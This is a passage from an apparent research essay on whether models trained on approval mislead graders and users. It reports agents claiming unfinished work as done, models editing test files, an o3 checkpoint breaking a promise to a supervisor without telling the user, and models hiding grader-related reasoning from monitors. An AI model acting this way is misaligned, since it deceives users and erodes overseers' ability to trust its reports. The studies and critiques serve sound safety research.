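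Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran the version with the general reward model. With the original setup, they reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 (8B), which can handle longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also marked in the reward model's prompt which quotations came from the story. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found almost no improvement.

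In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics define *reward hacking* as reward going up while accuracy goes down, so they say it disappeared in this run and conclude that the original result was fragile. Their definition is stricter than Wen and colleagues' own finding, which was that approval rose without much gain in correctness. This run still fits that finding, because reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance.

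Wen and colleagues replied that they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They said they never prompted the models to deceive or rewarded deception, and that many developers shorten their training texts. The critics answered that the paper did not mention these features, and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs. When ICLR Blogposts published the critique, it said the bugs alone were enough to threaten the paper's conclusions.

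The reply reasonably defends a narrower claim. Real graders often can't check what they approve, and the human evaluators in this study had three minutes for a passage that most people would need more than ten minutes to read. But the paper describes its pipeline as standard RLHF, and a pipeline that usually withholds the information needed to answer is a poor example of that. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve almost nothing except how well the policy argues.

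The rerun doesn't settle the question of persuasion, though, because the critics did not repeat the human study. Their final model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The critics also did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model lacked the same information.

The programming result has held up somewhat better, mainly because its faults are smaller. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The critics did not retrain this model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Apart from the bugs, the reward had an obvious weakness, since a program could earn full marks by passing two easy tests.

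Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants made more false claims after RLHF even when they had the facts, so missing information cannot explain all misleading answers. But the experiment did not measure whether people could catch the false claims. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They question how often it happens when developers use ordinary, paid raters who have the information they need.

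### Reporting unfinished work as done

When a model works as an agent, writing code or carrying out a long task, the user often reads its final report without inspecting the work. The user may then accept a false claim that the task is complete, just as they might accept a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The essay *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, on the forum LessWrong, says that current frontier models "oversell work, claim completion too early" and exploit flaws in their graders in ways that users would reasonably call dishonest.

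Training could encourage overclaiming when the grader doesn't always check the work. Suppose a grader reads an agent's report but checks the work only one time in five. An agent that has failed earns nothing by admitting it. If it claims success, it earns one point whenever the grader doesn't check, or 0.8 points on average. Admitting failure scores better on average only if the penalty for a false claim that gets caught is more than four points, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If a complete set of automatic tests decides the reward, a false claim earns nothing, because the reward doesn't depend on the report.

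That calculation describes an incentive but doesn't establish that the incentive caused the behaviour in any particular model. An agent may also report success because it has misread its test results, or because most of the project reports in its training text describe finished work. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a grader that always checks the work and the other with a grader that reads only the report, and then compare how often each copy makes false claims.

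The essay also says that when users catch these claims, the models tend to apologise and later do the same thing again. A person caught overselling would typically become defensive or try to cover it up, so the models' behaviour looks more like a habit of writing successful-sounding reports than a sustained effort to be believed. However, the apology is weak evidence, since raters may also have preferred models that apologise when challenged.

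## Do models favour and defend their own answers?

An agent that reports unfinished work as done may have judged the work too leniently because it was its own. Researchers can test for this ownership bias by keeping an answer fixed and changing who appears to have written it. Other experiments test whether a model keeps its answer when somebody disagrees.

### The same answer from two apparent authors

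Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models with public weights, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. In one version, the user asked the question, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn (the part of a chat the model normally writes), and the user then asked how likely it was to be right. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. The researchers tried all four options in both versions, so the models often had to judge answers they would not have chosen.

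They measured confidence in three ways. They asked whether the answer was true and recorded the probability that the model gave to "true", asked for a percentage, or asked the model to pick one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers. The table gives the average number of percentage points by which confidence rose when the answer was in the assistant's turn:

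| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six models, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the standard MMLU questions, confidence rose for all six models with all three methods, but by very different amounts. When the researchers asked for a percentage, it rose by 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen model. The extra confidence was mostly unjustified. Expected calibration error was 0.10 to 0.26 higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method.

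When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the versions differed in more than the apparent author. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't be the main influence, since a sycophantic model should trust the user's answer more. But the user only presented a question with an answer attached and never claimed to believe the answer, so a sycophantic model had no opinion to agree with.

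The researchers also compared each model with its base version to find out where the overconfidence comes from. They measured the probabilities each model gave the four options, testing the tuned version with and without the chat format. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised calibration error by 0.131, and adding the chat format raised the error by another 0.027. Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models when asked directly about their confidence, with or without the chat format. "Tuning" here covers everything developers do after training a model to predict text, so the comparison doesn't separate training on approval from training on example answers.

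Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. This needs no retraining, and it sometimes left a tuned model better calibrated than its base version. The improvement on MMLU is partly due to the test's design, though. Three of every four answers were wrong, so the average confidence should have been 25%. It was about 50–79% for answers in the assistant's turn and 34–61% for answers in the user's message. Anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration, even if the model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

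Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also rate their own actions more leniently, but that merely naming the model as the author does not produce the effect.

### Choosing between one's own answer and another

Developers often use models to judge other models' answers, so it matters whether a judge favours its own, a tendency researchers call *self-preference*. Self-preference is harder to interpret than ownership bias because the judge compares two different texts. A judge that usually picks its own answer may be biased, but it may also have written the better one.

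Researchers can deal with that problem by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. But if a question was too hard for a model to answer, it may also be too hard for the model to judge, and a judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and calculated

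$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks the other model's wrong answer})$$

Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. A judge that is only guessing should have a $\Delta$ of about zero.

The control removed most of the apparent bias, leaving only 10.4% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 pairs of answers. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers to MMLU questions 62% of the time, but this was only 19 points more often than it picked another model's wrong answers. Llama 3.2 (3B) picked its own wrong answers 13 points less often than another model's. GPT-4 had been one of the main examples of self-preference in earlier work on news summaries. With the control, it picked its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models'.

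Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues caution that it could still come from other features of the experiments. For example, the other model's wrong answer may have been worse than the judge's, or easier to recognise as wrong.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by changing a judge model's internal activity. Their best intervention reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, but its effects were unstable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer. They conclude that self-preference doesn't correspond to a single direction in the model's activity. If self-preference has several causes, an intervention that reduces it in one experiment may not work in another.

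### Errors that models correct for others

Models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and then let the model continue. The errors ranged from "the answer of 1 + 1 is 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui compared how often the model reached the right final answer in each case:

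$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On one set of mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but 65.5% of the time when it was in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was about 33%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

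The model's task differs between the two conditions. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to start a reply, and pointing out the error is a natural way to begin. The model can stop after writing "The answer is 3" in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that many of the models could have found the error but stopped writing before they did.

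Tsui inserted these errors, so they were not the models' own. In a separate test, Tsui showed models errors that they had made and failed to correct, presented as part of a user's message. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, so they were able to catch some of what they had left uncorrected, but they may not have known enough to catch the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

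Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In five common datasets for training assistants, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets of step-by-step reasoning, the median answers contained 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test was about mathematics but over 98% of these examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking. Models trained for extended reasoning had small blind spots, and some had negative ones.

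This is good evidence that training data affect self-correction, but the evidence for a link to approval is weaker. Tsui suggests that human raters and writers favour polished answers without visible mistakes, and that models therefore rarely learn to correct themselves mid-reply. But the experiment added examples to imitate and did not change what raters approved of.

### Keeping an answer that is in view

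A model can rate its own answer highly and still abandon it when somebody disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied both tendencies in one experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice and let it answer again. The advice supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer.

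In half the conditions, the model could see its first answer when it answered again. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". A person would usually remember the first answer, but a language model's only record of it is the conversation. The researchers could therefore measure the model's first choice and its confidence, then have it answer again without access to that choice.

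When answering questions about cities, Gemma 3 (12B) changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When an adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

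Some of the answers in the hidden condition changed because the model picked its answers partly at random, not because it reconsidered them. It would sometimes answer the same question differently if asked twice. Seeing the first answer stopped this variation. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never changed a first answer it could see.

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect:

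- To test whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones.
- To test whether the model trusted text in the conversation more than facts it had to recall, they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. It still changed its answer less often when it could see it, in 17.2% of cases against 33.2%.
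- To test whether the author mattered, they told the model that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A model can keep right answers and give up wrong ones without being attached to either, as in the earlier Canberra and Sydney example. But in the experiment with even numbers, Gemma failed to correct about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could otherwise do perfectly. In some of these cases the adviser had agreed with the wrong answer, so attachment isn't the only possible explanation.

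The experiment that credited the answer to another model provides the clearest evidence of ownership bias. An answer in the conversation affected Gemma's choice only if Gemma appeared to have written it.

### Giving too much weight to disagreement

The researchers also compared the model's reaction to advice with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. The model's new confidence should be

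$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If the model starts with confidence $p = 80\%$ and an adviser with accuracy $a = 70\%$ disagrees, its confidence $p'$ should fall to 63%. It should still keep its answer, because $p'$ stays above one half whenever $p$ is greater than $a$.

Gemma gave up its answers much more easily than that. When it could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as the formula implies. The researchers also estimated how confident it had to be at the start to keep its answer at least half the time:

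| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on questions with two options is no better than a coin toss. Yet when Gemma was 70% confident in its answer, disagreement from such an adviser usually led it to switch answers.

Supporting advice raised the model's confidence by only about 1.1 times the right amount. The two kinds of advice would differ somewhat in their effects even if the model overweighted both equally, because confidence can't rise above 100%. If the model in the example counted the adviser's opinion twice, opposing advice would lower its confidence by 2.2 times the right amount, and supporting advice would raise it by 1.5 times. So the ceiling on confidence explains only part of the difference.

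This is hard to describe as giving in to criticism, because in the hidden condition Gemma couldn't see which answer it had given and could recognise the advice as opposing only by working out its own answer again. When Gemma could see its answer, it was more confident in it and less likely to change it. After the researchers allowed for that added confidence, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have.

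### When a user objects

Users usually object without saying how accurate they are. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user asks a question such as "Are you sure?" after a model answers. If the model says yes, its first answer stands. Otherwise, the researchers take its final answer from the reply, and the user asks for confirmation only if one of the two answers is still unclear. These challenges lowered the models' accuracy, even though they gave no reason to think the first answer was wrong. A model might reasonably treat the question as weak evidence of a mistake, since people tend to ask it when they have noticed a problem, but it would then rarely abandon an answer it had good grounds for.

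The SycEval benchmark applies stronger pressure, using four levels of objection described in *FIGS* (2026). The challenger first simply contradicts the answer, then adds a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally a citation of an invented source. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), models changed their answers in about 58% of cases.

Most of the changes in that figure were from wrong answers to right ones. *FIGS* criticises the benchmark for counting both directions as sycophancy, since a model should correct a wrong answer after a valid challenge. However, a change to the right answer doesn't always mean that the model followed good evidence, because in the version that Yang and colleagues used, the objections to wrong answers also came with invented support. Either way, models that change their answers this often don't seem strongly attached to them.

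The conversational format itself seems to make models abandon their answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) collected pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions and used one answer to challenge the other in a second turn. Models often deferred to the challenge, even when they could pick the right answer if shown both side by side.

### A counterargument credited to the model

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to separate the persuasive force of an argument from the social pressure of an objection. They had a model write an argument for a wrong answer to an MMLU question. In a new session, they asked a model the same question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, without saying that anyone disagreed, and had it answer again.

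When the models had written the argument themselves but weren't told so, the seven of them abandoned an average of 48.7% of their correct answers. The share ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 (8B). When the researchers added a note that the model had produced this reasoning itself in an earlier session, in response to the same question, the average rose by 7.1 points. Every model changed its answer more often, but the increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and less than one point for two other models.

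The note telling the model that it had written the argument made the argument more persuasive. This note set two of the model's supposed outputs against each other, and a model that defended whatever it had said in the current conversation should have resisted the argument as much as before.

It is less clear that "written by you" has a special effect, because the researchers compared it only with an anonymous argument. Any named source might have made the argument more convincing. The note also left out that the model wrote the argument because it was told to. A model that believed the note would conclude that it had once arrived at a different answer through its own reasoning, which is a fair reason to be less sure of its current one.

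### Which explanation fits?

Some self-preference may arise because a model's own wording is familiar to it. A model gives high probability to the kind of text it would write, and it might rate such text more highly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that models favoured their own outputs. In nine of twelve pairings, judges built on Qwen models also favoured other models from that family, whose style may be similar.

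But familiar wording can't explain why a model would give two different verdicts on the same words. When models didn't know who had written an argument, their own arguments persuaded them about as much as another model's. In the condition with the longest arguments, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models abandoned 50.2% of their correct answers after an argument of their own and 48.6% after one by another model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were. The models tended to favour the one they had been told they were, and an instruction to be neutral hardly reduced this.

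A model might also have good reason to trust its earlier work. If it answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, an option it chose is much more likely to be right than one picked at random, which has a 25% chance. Learning that it chose an answer should therefore raise its confidence. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put answers that the models had not chosen in the assistant's turn. The models' average confidence in these answers, 50–79% depending on the method, was in the same range as their accuracy on such questions, 58–83%. A model that believed it had given these answers would behave in much this way, and the error would come from the answers the researchers had attributed to it.

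This explanation fits other results less well. Calibration also got worse on the questions without options, where the models judged answers they had generated, so the extra confidence was unjustified there too. In the latitude experiment, the first answer came from the same knowledge that the model used to answer again, so seeing it should have added little. An answer from another model of similar size would have been at least as good evidence, because that model might know different things. Yet Gemma was more reluctant to change an answer only when it appeared to be its own.

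Those results fit better with a tendency to stay consistent with the conversation. People usually stand by what they have just said, and a model that has learned to predict text will have learned this pattern. After answering B, it should therefore continue as if it believed B. A speaker can disagree with someone else's answer and still be consistent, which would explain why the effect vanished when the answer was presented to Gemma as another model's.

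Consistency can produce behaviour that looks like pride or self-justification. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its own opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the essay, and moved much further when the researchers gave it the impression that it could choose which side to take. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people and often explain it as self-justification. But an essay is also better evidence of its author's views when the author chose the side freely, so a model that predicts how such an author would continue should express a stronger opinion.

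The result of *Who Flips?* is harder to explain by consistency, because the note came from outside the conversation and argued against the model's current answer. The model may have trusted its own earlier reasoning, or it may generally tend to believe arguments with a named source. The experiments may not all be measuring the same tendency.

The last possibility is that the model is attached to its answer in a stronger sense, and treats the answer's acceptance as something to protect. The experiments give little support for this. An attached model would probably discount opposing advice, but Gemma gave it too much weight, and many models abandon right answers when someone merely expresses doubt. To show attachment, researchers would need a case in which a model defends its answer even though giving it up would be more accurate, more consistent and closer to what the user wants.

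### The missing test on base models

Even if ownership bias is real, training on approval may not have caused it. Models could have picked it up by learning how speakers behave in ordinary text, in which case base models should have it too.

None of the experiments above applied the authorship test to base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ordinary calibration in both base and tuned models, but moved answers between chat turns to change their apparent author only with tuned models. In Tsui's comparisons, "base model" means a tuned assistant without extended reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential to opposing advice, and propose testing models trained without RLHF.

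Researchers could run the test without a chat format by writing the conversation as a script between two named people and having the model continue as either the one who gave the answer or the one who heard it. They would then measure how much confidence each speaker expresses. For a fair comparison, they would need to use the same script with the tuned versions.

Without this control, nobody can attribute ownership bias to approval training. If base models already show the full effect, preference training did not create it. If the effect first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the cause may be the chat format or the polished example answers, which rarely contain corrections. An increase during preference training would point more directly to approval. Even that would not show that raters had rewarded models for standing by their answers. Preference training can also pass on habits that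 no rater judged, as it did when OLMo 3 learned to give way to objections.

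## Do models act on what they believe a grader will reward?

Habits left by training could explain almost everything in the last three sections. To test for reward-seeking, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader and keep everything else as constant as possible.

### Why ordinary behaviour cannot settle the question

If a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts customer records, and the grader runs tests that check the sorting, a model that aims to help the programmer and a model that aims to pass the tests will both write a function that works. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something the programmer doesn't want, which developers try to avoid. More training won't distinguish between them either. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward, so training doesn't penalise it.

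Cheating on tests can also be a habit, although it looks like better evidence that a model acts on what it believes a grader will reward. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" because this used to raise its score, and may keep doing so without representing a grader.

Some models mention graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data attached to the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, noted the conflict in its reasoning and gave an even number. Across a set of such tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit the grader in 39–42%. They must therefore have sometimes suited the grader without mentioning one, and counting mentions would miss those cases.

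Describing the grader in the prompt may also lead a model to recognise the test. One model that had to choose between a grader's preference and the users' wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Someone who saw only its choice would have concluded that it put users ahead of the grader.

### Giving a model new beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt. They had a language model write blog posts, company memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents from an invented world in which the grader had a particular taste. The researchers then trained the model they were studying to predict these documents, much as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each taste.

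The first tastes concerned choices in Python code that have no right answer. For example, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, and can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a *comprehension*. The documents described what the grader rewarded but didn't mention AI models adapting to it. Otherwise the model could have imitated the models it had read about, without caring about the grader.

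The simplest experiment would train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another on documents in which it prefers loops, then compare their code. But a model that wants to please users may treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users like, a problem the researchers call *belief transfer*. In early trials, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions. Behaviour in these trials changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

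In the final design, one copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the other reads the reverse. A model that wants to please users no longer has to guess what they like from the grader's taste. If its code still matches the grader's preference, a wish to please users can't easily explain it.

The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, which stood for the developer, and against EU law, which they expected to matter least. They gave each authority the same amount of text and described them all in similarly positive or neutral terms.

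### The log-odds gap

Take one coding style, such as comprehensions. Let $p_1$ be the share of programs that use it when the model has learned that the grader prefers it and the rival authority prefers the opposite, and let $p_2$ be the share when the two tastes are swapped. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the difference between the log-odds of these two shares:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

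A positive gap means the model follows the grader's tastes, and a negative gap means it follows the rival's. A gap of zero means swapping their tastes made no difference.

The researchers use log-odds because a difference in percentages makes large effects near 0% and 100% look small. A rise from 45% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 10% are both nine points. In log-odds, the first is 0.36 and the second is 2.4, reflecting that the behaviour became ten times as common. Since log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, they add one imaginary program with the style and one without it before calculating each rate.

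### Checks on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues first tried their method on models whose aims they knew, to check that it didn't find reward-seeking in every model. They took gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each version, they instructed the model to act for the chosen authority in an office setting with many conflicting preferences, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the rewritten runs.

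On short Python tasks, the method found the right target for all three versions. In the grader-pleasing version, for instance, the share of programs using comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points when the grader and the users swapped preferences. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method found the right target for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader.

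The researchers attribute the result to that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two. Its gaps had also moved towards users from the original's. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. A small gap in the grader's favour is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar model is not trying to please users, and changes in the gap during training are more informative.

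### Coding style across o3's training

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues looked for such a change using four checkpoints that OpenAI had saved, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that improved o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both ways of assigning the tastes, and gave these copies 14 coding tests.

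Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals grew during training. The gaps in pairs without the grader, such as users against the leadership, changed little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better or become more obedient to authorities in general, those gaps should have changed too.

The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, the short Python tasks and a task involving a promise, but mixed on the ethical dilemmas and the longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The longer exercises may prompt less reward-seeking, or models may recall the documents less often while working on them.

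### Breaking a promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a choice about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the access rights the tool required, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it. It could then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the work. The share of runs with a broken promise was as follows:

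| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The gaps in the last column follow from the rates:

$$\text{late: } \ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.90 + 2.31 \approx 4.2$$

$$\text{early: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.24}{0.76} \approx -0.41 + 1.15 \approx 0.75$$

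Raising $e$ to the power of each gap gives an odds ratio. For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high.

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise in close to 87% of runs. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, but the model kept the promise in most runs after learning that the grader wanted honesty. In both cases, it went against what it had learned about OpenAI's leadership. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

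The same copies also took a test in which they faced bad consequences unless they falsified regulatory reports. The belief about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

The honesty experiment compared only the grader with OpenAI's leadership and lacked a control that the coding-style experiment had, so it can't show by itself that the late checkpoint had become more sensitive to graders in particular. The documents also changed more than beliefs about the grader. In the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty and promises made the model more careful about them. Since this happened in both copies, it doesn't explain the difference between them.

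### Training models to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should give higher readings for models that have learned to exploit their graders. Redwood Research had separately trained two such models, from gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The training rewarded solutions that passed a set of tests, no matter how they passed, and both models learned to edit the test files.

On the short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how much the use of comprehensions changed with the grader's preference, averaged over the three rival authorities. The difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood also had the impression that the gpt-oss model adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. Kimi's small rise may also be due to the documents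 describing OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

The documents did not mention test files or how to tamper with them. Learning only to edit tests would not have led a model to build its lists the way a grader likes. The larger gap suggests that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat taught it something more general about satisfying graders. Most of the other coding tests gave similar results.

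### Which models, and whose approval?

These results concern automatic graders of computer code, not people. A late o3 checkpoint that sided with a grader against users was, if anything, less interested in the users' approval. The experiments don't show whether a model would flatter someone because it believed a human rater liked flattery. Researchers could test this by using the same method with documents about what raters reward in advice or essays.

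They also don't show how strongly a finished assistant seeks reward. The o3 checkpoints came from a single training run and had no safety training. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might only teach the model what graders want in safety tests. Most of the tasks were also short and simple compared with the work people now give agents.

The documents may also have carried unintended messages. One sample presents comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise and mentions a 96% pass rate on quality checks. A model that wanted to write good code might follow such a grader because it respected the grader's judgment. Højmark and colleagues accept that such differences can distort a single measurement, but argue that they can't explain a change between checkpoints that were given the same documents. That holds unless later checkpoints also give more weight to signs of quality, and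 even that would not explain why a model breaks a promise.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models that could state a new belief when asked often failed to use it in a task. An apparent lack of reward-seeking may therefore mean only that the documents had little effect. More capable models might also notice that someone had planted the belief and hide their reaction to it.

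The study compared the grader with only three rivals, so another authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have influenced the models more. Each rate also came from a single training run. Five runs of one setting with a smaller model gave final rates between 82% and 86%. This range understates the random variation because the runs used heavily overlapping sets of documents, but it is still far smaller than the main effects.

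### Signs of grader awareness inside a model

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders in a model's internal activity, without having to plant them first. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes reasoning about being graded as significant and not always put into words. The detailed analysis used a somewhat different version of the model from the one released.

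The researchers used *natural language autoencoders*, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. They sampled 50 points in each transcript from training on programming tasks, translated the activity at each point, and had another model judge whether the translation referred to a grader. They classified the results as *nominal* awareness, where the model only registers that a grader exists, or *exploitative* awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

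Most of the awareness was nominal. Exploitative awareness occurred almost entirely in the training tasks that Anthropic classed as easier to exploit, where a model judges aspects of the behaviour as well as whether the code works. Both kinds of awareness became more common in those tasks as training went on. A monitor that read only the trained model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

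The translations can be wrong, so the researchers checked them with simpler measurements. They recorded the model's activity on a phrase about writing code, with and without an added mention of grading, and used the difference as a "direction" for grader awareness. Transcripts marked as grader-aware based on the translations lay further along this direction. A third technique, which breaks activity down into many separate features, did not detect grader awareness.

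A model could know about its grader without acting on that knowledge. To test for an effect on behaviour, Anthropic weakened the pattern for grader awareness while the model worked on the easily exploited tasks. Three habits became less common in what it wrote to the user:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

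The model's reward for behaviour fell too, so the graders had apparently been rewarding these habits. The code itself changed little.

These three habits fit the everyday idea of seeking approval better than o3's choice of quotation marks does, because they all make the work look careful and obedient to whoever reads the report. But the effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour when it weakened the pattern.

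Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's real use inside the company, as one would expect if the model had learned which situations involve a grader. This suggests that some rewarded behaviour may not carry over to users. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness decreased only modestly. Awareness therefore isn't the only cause, and some of the habits must depend on other features of the training prompts.

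Written reasoning may become a less useful check on internal measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### When a model marks its own work

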